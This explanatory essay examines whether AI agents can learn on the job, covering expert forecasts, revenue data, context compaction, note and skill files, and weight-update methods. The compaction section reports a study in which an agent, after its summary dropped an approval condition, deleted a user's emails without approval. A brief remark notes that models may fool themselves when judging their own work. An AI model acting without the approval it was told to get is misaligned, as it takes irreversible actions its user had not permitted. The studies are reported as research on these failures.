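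No one can build a replica of an election, a lawsuit or a new company for a model to practise on. The outcome takes months or years and depends on other people, and nobody can rerun a campaign with one speech changed to see what difference it made. Patel argues that in such fields a model must learn as people do, from small amounts of messy real experience, because the relevant data doesn't exist in any other form. Developers are betting that a model trained on enough tasks it can practise will become a general learner that can handle the rest. Patel calls this an open empirical question, but he doubts it, partly because Amodei told him that a model trained on short contexts may do worse on long ones. If skill doesn't carry over from short tasks to long ones, he sees little reason to expect it to carry over from office exercises to building a business.

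Amodei is far more confident. He told Patel in February that models already generalise substantially from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, and he expressed only a little doubt about cases such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Neither of them offered measurements to support their view.

Patel's examples in this essay, such as winning an election, also differ somewhat from the office jobs he began with. A clerk who matches invoices finds out within days or weeks whether she got them right, and her firm has years of old invoices with known outcomes, which would make a decent practice environment. The argument from rehearsal therefore applies most to senior and entrepreneurial work, where feedback is slow and no two cases are alike. For routine jobs, the cost of building the practice environment is the more serious obstacle.

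A longer context window doesn't obviously make an instance good at a job on its first day. An instance could remember everything that had happened to it and still be poor at something obscure that its training never covered. Getting good at it may take training on the specific unusual things the instance encounters. Even if *Prosaic Continual Learning* and other optimistic accounts are right that memory will soon be much better, an agent in its first week in an unusual laboratory would still be slow. A commenter on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, an essay that doubts a long context can be enough, disagrees. The commenter argues that because a model writes as it works and then reads what it has written, it can use a long context to learn things that would never fit into a single step of computation, and that reinforcement learning could make models better at this.

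### How soon a fix could come

Premise 4 is a forecast about research, and the people best placed to know disagree with Patel, though they also have products to sell. In a July 2025 interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei compared continual learning with reasoning. He said reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, but then reinforcement learning that let the model write things down as it worked solved the problem. He mentioned "maybe some evidence" that continual learning would go the same way, with more scale and a slightly different way of thinking, but didn't say what the evidence was. He also thought nothing prevented a context of 100 million words, about what a person hears in a lifetime, and that this would fill many of the gaps, but not all.

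By February 2026 he thought that in-context learning and broad training together might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and were certainly enough for trillions of dollars in revenue. He described in-context learning as a somewhat weaker and shorter-term version of how people learn on the job, and reckoned that a million tokens could amount to days of human learning. That is much less than the six months Patel has in mind, so the argument depends heavily on the broad training.

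Patel draws a different lesson from the history of reasoning models. The method looks simple in hindsight, yet two years passed between GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Mowshowitz answers that researchers spent most of that time coming up with the idea and committing to it, and that implementing it took about four months once they knew it worked. Both accounts fit the dates. They imply that a solution to on-the-job learning could spread very fast once somebody finds it, but they don't indicate when somebody will.

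Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecasting scenario AI 2027, commented on Patel's essay that they seriously disagreed only about continual learning. He gave even odds that it would arrive by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel's estimate. He expects AI to become a superhuman programmer first and speed up AI research so much that an idea otherwise due in 2032 would arrive the same year AI reached that level. In AI 2027, developers fine-tune the model on recent real-world work every week, then every day, until something more elegant replaces this. Patel returned to this kind of reasoning in December and found it very implausible. He doubted that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that had defeated people for most of a century. But researchers don't obviously need to have an ability in order to invent it. The engineers who built the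 first chess computers that beat world champions couldn't have beaten the champions themselves. It is more reasonable to doubt that AI can do good research without learning as it goes, since research is itself a job that takes a long time to learn.

Transformer reports that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks on-the-job learning is "three or four or five" big papers away from being solved. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the same outlet that a system with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out which problem it was trying to solve. He said nobody had demonstrated this. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

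Sholto Douglas, another Anthropic researcher, made the forecast most open to being proved wrong when he predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Nobody appears to have judged it formally, and almost three months of the year remain. It hasn't come true in Patel's sense, since in August he was still writing about what would change once continual learning works. Douglas could claim success under a looser definition that includes agents that keep good notes. Patel anticipated this kind of argument in December, when he predicted that some developer would release a feature in 2026 and call it continual learning, that it would be real progress, and that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years.

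Even with a working method, an agent's learning would have to survive the release of new models. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* raises the question of what happens to that learning when the model resets every two months. On the illustrative curve used earlier, a worker who forgot everything every two months would average 0.53 of a veteran's output, compared with 0.40 for one who never learned and 0.90 for an employee who stayed for two years. Learning stored in weights is therefore worth much less unless the developer can transfer it to the next model. Notes have an advantage because a new model can read them on its first day.

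### Other names for the gap

Some researchers accept that models make poor long-term employees but attribute this to a different defect. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning on Patel's podcast in late 2025. His deeper complaint was that models generalise far worse than people do. In the invoice job, a person who discovers that one supplier bills freight separately will wonder whether others do too. If a model stores that fact and applies it only to that supplier, saving more facts won't help it much.

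In an interview with Patel that autumn, Karpathy said that agents lacked continual learning, but also that they weren't intelligent enough, couldn't handle enough kinds of input besides text, and were bad at using computers. He expected fixing all of these problems to take about a decade. If he is right, solving continual learning alone would produce an agent that remembers everything about an office but still can't reliably operate its software. Several of the other faculties could also improve a great deal before anyone solves continual learning, with large effects on what agents are worth.

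The most useful alternative is sample efficiency, or how much a learner improves per unit of experience. Greenblatt says that when models learn from their own work, they gain less from each lesson than people do. They are also worse at judging whether they did something well, at least once training gives them an incentive to fool themselves. He regards both as matters of degree that are already improving. An agent that updated its weights every night and forgot nothing would still be no use as a trainee if it needed a thousand corrections to learn each lesson.

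The right fix depends on the diagnosis. Good notes might be enough if the problem is persistence, but if it is sample efficiency, enabling weight updates would achieve little until the model learned more from each one. Patel's June 2026 essay moves towards the second view, arguing that experience with elections and lawsuits is too scarce for an inefficient learner. Andrew Lampinen, in Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, likewise thinks that people are still better at continual learning than AI, and that his field spent years on the wrong problems.

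Greenblatt's version also shows how demanding Patel's standard is. He puts the computation in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10²³ operations, and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ before long, more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. A system that matched human learning efficiency with the same computation would therefore become vastly superhuman almost at once. He infers that real systems will learn less efficiently than people or need more computation for each lesson, and he expects AI to automate AI research fully before it matches the best human learners. If so, AI could transform office work by other means years before it reaches Patel's 2032 milestone.

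He also doubted that learning was the main constraint on most tasks in 2025. Agents couldn't match what a human programmer did in three hours, and he thought they usually failed because they were confused or bad at acting on their own. Patel's conclusion could then be right for a different reason. Greenblatt, too, was sceptical that the models of 2025 would automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress.

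### The record of 2025 and 2026

Nobody can check Patel's figure of 25% directly, because AI progress didn't stall. In 2026, models improved a great deal, but the leading developers still didn't update the models' weights from each job. If missing on-the-job learning were a hard limit on value, one would expect AI revenue to level off.

Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, with another few billion added in January 2026. Reuters (2026), citing a single source, reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

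Patel argued in December that revenue supports his side, because companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on models that matched knowledge workers, and actual revenues were four orders of magnitude too low. He dismissed the usual explanation, that firms adopt new technology slowly, as "cope". He said a skilled immigrant can start work immediately, and an AI should be even easier to hire, since it could read a company's whole message archive in minutes and the employer could copy one that had already proved itself. Amodei answered in February that the delays are real, because a large company has to get a new tool past its lawyers and security team and then explain it to 3,000 developers. But he agreed that nobody had yet built his country of geniuses, and said that everyone in Washington would know if somebody had.

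Patel puts the world's wages at $50 trillion, which is at least 5,000 times Anthropic's revenue at the end of 2025 but less than 800 times its revenue in July 2026. The ratio is still huge, but it fell to about a seventh of its earlier value in seven months without any breakthrough in continual learning. Revenue is also a poor measure of how capable a worker is. Competition and the price of computing determine what a developer can charge, so even a perfect substitute for a clerk might sell for much less than a clerk's wage.

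The change in how people work looks just as dramatic inside Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is the company's own, and it measures only who typed the code. Patel remarked to Amodei that by that standard compilers, which translate source code for machines, have written all the lines for decades. Amodei calls the share of lines a very weak criterion. In February he estimated that coding models sped up the work as a whole by 15 to 20%, compared with about 5% six months earlier.

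Surveys and studies of other companies also show larger gains in activity than in results. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

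These findings are what Patel would expect, but they don't need his explanation. Suppose that AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else about producing a release. Releases will become 1.3 times as frequent if coding accounts for a share p of the work, where

(1 − p) + p/2.8 = 1/1.3

which gives p ≈ 0.36. If coding takes a little over a third of the time and people still do the testing, planning and approval at their old speed, the whole gap follows from that. The 180% is an upper figure and measures activity, so this is only an illustration. Some of the slow remainder may be slow precisely because it needs people who know the company, in which case missing local knowledge does play a part. The totals can't show how much. McKinsey's flat line is similarly ambiguous, because it counts how many firms saw any effect and would miss larger gains at the firms that already had one.

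The revenue figures also can't show that the lack of learning doesn't reduce revenue. Between 2025 and 2026 developers released better models, harnesses became better at saving and retrieving notes, and customers learned how to use both. All three raise revenue, and better note-keeping partly remedies the problem Patel described. His podcast is a small example of these combined effects. In February 2026 he rated models at perhaps seven out of ten for picking clips, better than the five he had given them for his podcast tasks in 2025, but he still hired people and still couldn't teach the models his preferences over time.

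The record rules out the strong version of the argument, that AI instances can't become much more valuable until they learn on the job. Testing the weaker version, that they would be worth far more if they learned on the job, requires comparing jobs. If Patel is right, AI should help most where the work leaves a complete written record, and least where experienced staff carry the important facts in their heads. Coding's lead over other office work fits this, and in 2025 he exempted software from his doubts about written summaries. But coding is also the easiest kind of work to practise and grade automatically, so its lead would look the same even if missing local knowledge hardly mattered.

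## Keeping experience as text: long contexts, notes and retrieved memories

Coding agents benefit from a record that people have already written. In other jobs, the harness can build such a record from the agent's own work and put it back into the context window later, without changing the weights. It can keep the full history in context, summarize it, have the agent write notes or skill files, or store many short lessons for the agent to search. All of these can help, but models are still poor at selecting what to keep and often fail to use what they have kept.

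### The full history in context

The simplest design saves everything in order, including instructions, invoices, tool results and corrections. The whole record stays in the model's context at every step, so nobody has to judge what will matter, but the record can become very large.

As a model reads, it computes numbers called keys and values for each token in each of its layers. Later tokens use the keys to find relevant earlier tokens, and the values to draw information from them. The server caches these numbers so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new word. Take an illustrative model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values) of dimension 128, and 2 bytes per number. Its cache takes

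2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. At the rate assumed earlier, the invoice agent produces 25 million tokens in 125 working days, which would need a cache of about 8 TB. No single AI chip has nearly that much memory, and every agent with a different history needs its own cache.

Newer designs need a much smaller cache. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) needs a tenth of its predecessor's cache at a million tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reduces the part of the cache that grows with the history to 890 bytes per token, mainly by sharing keys and values between layers and storing them at lower precision. At that rate, six months of work would take about 22 GB, which one chip could hold. But both models accept at most a million tokens, far less than six months of work.

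Computation needn't grow in proportion to the history either. Going from 4,000 to a million tokens of context raises V4.1-Flash's computation per generated token by only a quarter, because the model attends in full to only a small selection of earlier entries. A very long context therefore works somewhat like a search, and an old correction in the window can have little influence if the model doesn't select it at the right moment.

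Models sometimes fail to use information in their context. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that agents given a clean transcript of everything so far ignored up to half of the facts in it on tests that involved several facts. Length alone doesn't seem to be the main problem. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) padded a prompt to about 790,000 tokens, and accuracy changed by less than 4 percentage points. They also found that putting raw records of past tasks in context raised the success rate of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, from 54% to 90% on ALFWorld's household tasks.

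### Compressing the history into a summary

Long-running agents usually compress their history, which developers call compaction. *Slipstream* (2026) describes a procedure in which the agent pauses while a model writes a summary, then continues with the summary in place of the history. Harnesses often do this well before the context window is full, because models tend to get worse as it fills. Claude Code and Codex both use model-written summaries, according to *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026).

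*RECAP* (2026) uses a prompt requesting a handoff summary for another agent that will resume the task. The summary should cover progress and decisions, constraints, next steps and any critical data. The harness then builds a new context from the original task prompt, the summary, and the agent's latest action with its result. It drops everything else, including any earlier summary.

A model therefore decides what to keep when it can't know what the next hundred invoices will look like. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that nobody can detect compaction errors from the compacted context alone. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* also found that four models wrote summaries of about the same length however much history they covered, so a longer history loses more detail.

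Repeated summaries compound the loss. If the invoice agent summarizes its history once a day and each summary has a 99% chance of keeping a given fact, the fact has a 28% chance of surviving 125 days. At 95% per summary, the chance is about 0.2%. Facts that come up every day should survive more often because they re-enter the history, so the facts most at risk are those the agent needs only twice a year.

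*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) argues that compression discards exact values, edge cases and exceptions to general rules first. *Learning on the Job* cites it for the finding that compression lost 60% of facts. Exceptions are much of what a newcomer to an office has to learn, so losing them is bad for an agent that is supposed to become experienced.

Summaries can also drop standing instructions. In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent clearing out a user's emails needs approval before it deletes any. The summary leaves out that condition and describes the job as deleting promotional mail and spam. When the user asks the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval. Summaries kept at most 28.6% of a set of naturally occurring constraints from coding work. The paper's remedy is to extract such constraints and store them separately from the summary.

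These losses don't always show up in test scores. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens for two models with million-token windows, and their performance on long tasks barely changed. Saving the full history to a file didn't consistently help either. One plausible reason is that a benchmark task has one clearly stated goal and leaves most of its intermediate results in files the agent can reread. A six-month job has many goals, some of which a manager may have mentioned only once, months earlier.

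### Notes and skill files

The harness can also save notes to files that outlast the session. A common format is the skill file, whose structure *SkillsBench* (2026) describes. A skill file starts with a name and a one-line description, which the agent uses to find it, and then gives the instructions. The same folder can hold scripts or other resources.

Either a person or the agent can write a skill file, and so far the results have depended heavily on which of them does. In three combinations of model and harness, curated files raised the success rate on SkillsBench by 18.2 to 24.8 percentage points, while files that the models wrote for themselves lowered it by 8.1 to 11.5 points.

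But the models wrote their files in a session where they were told not to solve the task, so this wasn't a test of learning from experience. *FinSkillBench* (2026) also found, on investment tasks, that self-written skills usually don't help straight away. It notes that they might still be useful if an agent kept, tested and corrected them over many tasks.

Even a well-written skill file can hurt an agent's work if it doesn't suit the task. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) found that skill files help when they supply a concrete procedure the agent would otherwise leave out, and hurt when their templates override the task's own instructions. *SoK* (2026), a review of agent skills, reports that focused files of moderate length raised success by 18.8 points, while exhaustive ones lowered it by 2.9 points.

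Notes also become expensive if the agent keeps them all in one file and reads the file before every job. Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Decoupling Memory from Context*, show that the total amount of reading can then grow with the square of the number of lessons. Suppose the invoice agent adds a 500-token lesson every day and handles 100 invoices a day. By day 125, the file is 62,500 tokens long and the agent has read

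500 × 100 × (1 + 2 + … + 125) ≈ 394 million tokens

of its own notes. If it looked up only the five most relevant lessons each time, it would have read about 31 million.

### How rewriting damages good notes

An agent can keep its notes short by merging them into general rules as it goes. Zhang and colleagues found that this can make an agent perform worse than it would with no notes, even when the experience behind them was good. Without any memory, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 19 ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver has to work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The researchers then showed it the correct solutions one at a time and had it update its lessons after each one. After ten rounds, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons in a single pass over all the solutions, it still solved all 19.

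Starting with puzzles that the model has just solved may exaggerate the fall, since some of those successes could have been luck. A fairer test used a wider set of 33 puzzles, with ten repeats. GPT-5.4 averaged 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten. Selecting for lucky successes can't explain the drop between the first round and the tenth.

The notes often helped at first. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rate was 20% without notes, 64% with notes distilled from 8 examples, and 20% again with notes from 128 examples.

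Zhang and colleagues identify several errors behind the decline. The model merges experiences that don't belong together, or drops the condition under which a lesson applies. For example, "this supplier bills freight separately" might become "suppliers bill freight separately", and the invoice agent would look for freight bills that don't exist. When the examples are all alike, the model writes rules that fit only those examples. One bad entry can do a lot of damage. A workflow in the WebShop notes led the agent to keep clicking through pages of results instead of buying, and deleting it raised the success rate.

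To find out which part of the process caused the harm, the researchers restricted what GPT-5.4 could do to its notes over 400 steps of puzzle solving.

| What the model did with its experience | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrote existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Added and deleted lessons but never edited them | 64.0% |
| Only added lessons, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
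| Kept the raw records and wrote no lessons | 76.6% |

Keeping the raw records worked best, but over months of work the records become too long to fit in the context. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will eventually have to generalise. They recommend that agents do so selectively and keep the original records to check against.

Stronger models only partly avoid the problem. When the researchers let a coding agent manage its memory freely, GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above its score without memory.

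Another remedy is to test each rule against later work. *Holding a Steady Course* (Fan, Steenhoek and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ties every claim in a skill file to evidence from a task whose result a program has checked. Later successes can confirm the claim, and the system hides it if new evidence contradicts it. On sequences of related tasks, this raised Claude Opus 4.6's success rate from 44.0% to 65.7%, at about four times the cost per task. It lowered the success rate of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from 37.3% to 28.9%, so the method may need a fairly capable model.

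### Lessons that the agent searches for

*Learning on the Job* tests a memory of many short lessons that the agent searches as needed. The tasks come from the banking part of τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. Another model plays the customer, and the agent has to find the relevant rules among about 700 policy documents and make the right changes to a database. The agent attempted each of the 97 tasks four times, and it finished the first attempt at every task before starting any second attempt. Its weights stayed fixed throughout.

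The agent could save a lesson only after a conversation ended, written as a rule of the form "when this happens, do that". In one condition, it was told only whether it had passed or failed. In another, it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. The harness prompted the agent to search its memory at the start of each later conversation, but never inserted lessons automatically.

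The baseline could search the policy documents but kept nothing between attempts. With Mistral Large, it succeeded on 6.4% of attempts. Learning from the pass/fail verdict raised this to 10.3%, or 1.6 times the baseline, and learning from corrections raised it to 17.0%, the 2.6-fold gain mentioned earlier. Corrections also raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%, and each model did better after reading the other's lessons.

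These averages include the first attempt, when the agent had no lesson about that task, so they understate what it had learned by the end. With corrections, Mistral Large passed 9 of the 97 tasks on the first attempt and 23 on the fourth. That is a large improvement, but still a low score for an agent that had received the right answer after every failure. It also failed about a third of the tasks it had passed on the previous attempt.

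One possible explanation is that the agent found the right lesson but didn't use it. In the harder tests in *When Does Memory Help?*, the retrieved text contained the correct value 55 times, but the agent acted on it only 30 times. Harnesses may contribute by presenting memories as advice. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), the prompt introduces each distilled lesson as guidance that the agent should adapt to what it observes. This offers some protection against bad lessons but also lets the agent disregard good ones.

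The banking experiment was easier than a real job in some important ways. The agent saw the same tasks four times, and the feedback was always correct, whereas a real customer might accept a wrong answer or never reply. The lessons did not appear to help with new tasks. Late in the first round, the memory already held lessons from most of the other tasks, yet first attempts went no better than without memory. The paper suggests this is because each task depends on its own rule. The result is still useful because recurring cases are a large part of many jobs, but it is evidence that the agent remembers cases, not that it gets better at banking in general. The researchers ran each condition only once, and they work for The Memory Company, which built the memory system.

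### Rules that have expired

A lesson that was correct when the agent wrote it can be wrong three months later. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios on everyday topics in which new information makes an old memory invalid. Models often accepted outdated assumptions in questions. They also struggled to recognise that one change should invalidate related memories. For example, if another company buys a supplier, the invoice agent should doubt its notes on the supplier's bank details and freight charges, even if nobody mentions either.

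*When Does Memory Help?* planted outdated records in several memory systems and found statistically significant harm in only one, though the test was small. It also compared two ways of extracting facts for storage. A language model accepted some corrupted records that rigid text patterns had rejected, so more flexible extraction may let in more errors.

In *Learning on the Job*, the bank's documents take precedence over the agent's lessons wherever the two conflict. This safeguard is sensible but works only for rules that somebody keeps up to date in writing. If the finance director stops wanting exceptions on a separate sheet, there may be no document that contradicts the old note.

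### Training models to keep better notes

*Connect the Dots* (2026), by Chen, Shi and colleagues at Alibaba, argues that models need explicit training to keep and use notes about their surroundings. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to solve each task from scratch, so it does little to reward taking notes for later.

In this method, the model does several different tasks in the same environment, updating a short note after each one and keeping the note in its context for the next. Training rewards each note according to the model's average success on the tasks that follow it, so the model learns to write down what will help later. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the note changes.

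The simplest test was a game in which the model crosses a grid without falling into holes. The game has four buttons, and each new environment scrambles which button moves in which direction. This mapping is a very small piece of local knowledge that the model can't work out from general skill, so it has to try the buttons and record what each one does.

Before training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, succeeded on 18% of first tasks and 28% of fourth tasks. After training, it succeeded on 45% and 76%, so the improvement from the first task to the fourth grew from 10 percentage points to 31. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, did worse on a path-finding task with its own notes than without them before training, but after training it did better on later tasks.

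These results suggest that poor note-keeping is partly a lack of training, in which case the decline that Zhang and colleagues measured may not be permanent. But the model worked through only four or eight tasks in a row and kept a single piece of text. In a simulated computer terminal, later tasks went no better than earlier ones, probably because the tasks had little in common. Handling six months of invoices would be much harder, because the agent would have to manage thousands of facts and work out for itself which ones still held.

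### Whether text can carry tacit skill

Tacit skill is skill a person can use but can't fully explain. An experienced clerk may sense that an invoice is wrong before she can say why. If much of a job depends on tacit skill, even an agent with excellent notes will fall short of an experienced employee.

But a model can learn a skill from records that don't explain it. The harness could show the model two hundred old invoices with the clerk's verdicts, and the model might pick up a pattern that she has never put into words. Patel's co-writing sessions worked a little like this. Raw records also worked well in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that examples contain useful information that written lessons lose. Mowshowitz says that once he works out how to make AI do something, it can keep doing it. This is an advantage over a person who gets out of practice, although the banking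 agent failed on many tasks it had just passed.

However, examples contain only what somebody recorded. A written log of a video edit would leave out most of the sound and timing the editor responded to. Models that can process images and sound could use a fuller record, but it would fill the context window much faster. Patel's saxophone argument also still has some force. Practice changes the player, whereas a model with fixed weights must relearn the pattern from its examples in every session. If a skill takes thousands of examples to learn, training it into the weights once may take less computation than rereading them before every job. Text works better for a model that already has most of the skill, like the experienced player joining a new band.

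None of these experiments isolates tacit skill. A person could write down each of the button directions and bank policies in a sentence or two, yet models still had trouble keeping such knowledge in a form they reliably used. Explicit knowledge may therefore be a more immediate problem than tacit skill for an agent doing routine office work.

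## Writing experience into the weights

An agent that learned by changing its weights wouldn't have to find and reread its notes before every job, and it might pick up habits that nobody had put into words. But a model uses the same weights for many abilities, so training it on one supplier's invoices can change how it handles another's, or make it worse at arithmetic. Researchers have several ways to limit this damage, but they have mostly tested these on small models, over tens of tasks or at most a few thousand facts, with uneven results.

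### Why learning one thing can damage another

Suppose a tiny model scores whether a supplier bills freight separately, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. It has one weight, w_s, that it uses for every supplier, and two others, w_A and w_B, that it uses only for supplier A and supplier B:

score for A = w_s + w_A
score for B = w_s + w_B

All three weights start at 0. Supplier B doesn't bill freight separately, so its score is already right. Supplier A does, so its score should be 1.

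Training moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and moves weights with more influence on the score further. Since w_s and w_A have equal influence on A's score, training on A alone raises both to 0.5. This corrects A's score but also raises B's to 0.5, although the training data contained nothing about B. If the company then trains on B alone, w_s and w_B each fall by 0.25. B's score returns to 0, but A's drops to 0.75, so learning about B has made the model partly forget A.

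The same thing happens with billions of weights. If the model takes a small training step on task A with step size η, the error on task B changes by approximately

ΔL_B ≈ −η ∇L_A · ∇L_B

where each gradient ∇L lists how the error on that task responds to each weight. When the two gradients point in similar directions, practising A also improves B. When they are at right angles, B stays about the same, and when they point in opposing directions, B gets worse. In the example, A's training pushes w_s up and B's pushes it down. Researchers described this problem in neural networks as early as 1989, and Infinite Faculty calls it the original problem of continual learning.

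Sharing weights is also how a model generalises. If most suppliers billed freight separately, raising B's score to 0.5 would have been a sensible guess. A model with no shared weights would never forget A while learning B, but it also couldn't apply anything it learned about A to B.

Forgetting is avoidable in this example. Setting w_s to 1/3, w_A to 2/3 and w_B to −1/3 gets both suppliers right, and the model will approach those values if the company keeps alternating between A and B. A's remaining error falls by three quarters in each round, starting with a drop from 0.25 to 0.0625. The forgetting comes from training on one supplier without the other, which is what an agent does when it learns from its work as it arrives.

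### The main ways to update a model

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight to make the desired text or actions more likely. This leaves the most room for new learning, but also for disrupting what the model learned before.

Low-rank adapters, usually called LoRA, restrict the change. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and training adds the product of two thin matrices to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

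Here r is the rank, which sets how thin B and A are, and α scales the update. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together have 131,072, which is less than 1% as many. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that this method learns less than full fine-tuning but also forgets less of what the model could already do. An adapter is also easy to remove, because the original weights are still there.

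Replay mixes old material into the new training. In *In-Cell Learning*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) taught a model several sets of facts in sequence. After five later updates, the model retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first set, but 84.8% if each update also replayed a sample of the earlier sets. Replay was the most effective single change they tried, but recall over 3,000 facts was still only 31.0%, compared with 61.2% when the model was trained on everything at once.

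Replay may protect old knowledge but make new material harder to learn. In two other runs of six sets each, a model with 8 billion weights ended each run with at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from every earlier set. But its score on newly taught material fell from 0.761 to 0.376 in one run and from 0.818 to 0.447 in the other, so it was getting worse at learning. Replay also requires the old data. Customers who fine-tune a downloaded model usually don't have its original training set, and they may have to delete some of their own records.

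Distillation can move experience from the context into the weights. A copy of the model with the relevant notes in its context acts as the teacher, and a copy without them is the student. Training pushes the student's probabilities for each word of an answer towards the teacher's. The teacher writes the answers in off-policy distillation, while in on-policy distillation the student writes them, so it gets corrections in the situations that its own mistakes lead to. If a note doesn't affect the teacher's probabilities, as is often the case, the student won't learn it.

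Reinforcement learning on deployment outcomes requires a way to tell good results from bad ones, but it doesn't require notes. A common method, GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt's score with the average. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all 16 fail, every difference is zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

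A working agent can rarely try the same thing 16 times. For example, it can pay an invoice only once. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns from single attempts. It stores recent attempts in a buffer and reuses each one for several updates. With one of the training methods tested, results improved as attempts stayed in the buffer longer, up to 25 updates. Beyond that, training became unstable because the old attempts came from a version of the model that behaved too differently from the current one.

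Other researchers change the model's design so that some parts learn quickly and others slowly. In Google's Nested Learning, the fast parts can absorb recent experience while the slow ones preserve older knowledge. Sparse memory fine-tuning, from Lin and colleagues in 2025, gives the model many memory slots, activates only a few for any input, and trains only those. In the freight example, this would resemble training w_A and leaving w_s unchanged.

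Restricting which weights an update can change protects old abilities but can also limit what the model learns. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested Cartridges, a method that freezes the main model and trains a small extra component for each new body of material. Cartridges lost less performance than methods that rewrite instructions when moving between unrelated subjects, but it did not improve steadily on the new subjects.

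### Twenty facts in a row

Learning one isolated fact is about the simplest thing an agent could do with its weights, but O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) found in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* that even this goes badly when repeated. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on twenty invented facts, one after another. One such fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a separate adapter for each fact and merged it into the weights before starting on the next.

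One version of the experiment repeated each fact in two fixed formats during training. The other used 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions with answers, consequences in a particular situation, and contrasts with what people normally believe. The researchers tested the model with new questions. Some required it to use the fact, such as one asking whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

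After learning the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen if it had learned by repetition, and 46% if it had learned from varied examples. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%.

Repetition taught the model to recite a fact more than to use it. Right after learning a fact this way, the model often stated it without properly answering the question, and training for eight times as long didn't consistently help. In a further experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact by either method, then ten more facts by either method, and tested the first one again. Whether the model retained the first fact depended on the method used to teach the later ones.

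| How the model learned the first fact | Accuracy after ten later facts taught by repetition | Accuracy after ten later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| By repetition | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| From varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Changing how the model learned the first fact made no clear difference. Using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the first fact by 37.6 percentage points (confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3).

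The freight model behaves in much the same way. After training on A, A's score can change only if training on B moves w_s, and it changes by exactly as much as w_s does, however the model learned about A. The further the later training moves the weights that the earlier fact depends on, the more the score for that fact changes.

O'Neill and colleagues report that 24 training steps on one sentence change the weights more overall than 24 steps spread across varied examples. This is probably because steps on the same sentence keep pushing the weights in the same direction, while steps on varied examples partly cancel out except on the fact they share. The researchers didn't control for the size of the updates, so the benefit of varied examples may come partly from smaller weight changes rather than from variety itself. If so, a gentler training schedule might recover some of that benefit without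 varied examples.

Later facts also seem to displace earlier ones in the model's answers. Among facts that the model had learned by repetition and could no longer use at all, 68.8% of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. Yet the model still assigned the original sentences a higher probability than it had before training, and a typical sentence kept 69% of the increase from training. Some of the forgetting may therefore be a failure to retrieve the right fact, although O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that anyone could recover it.

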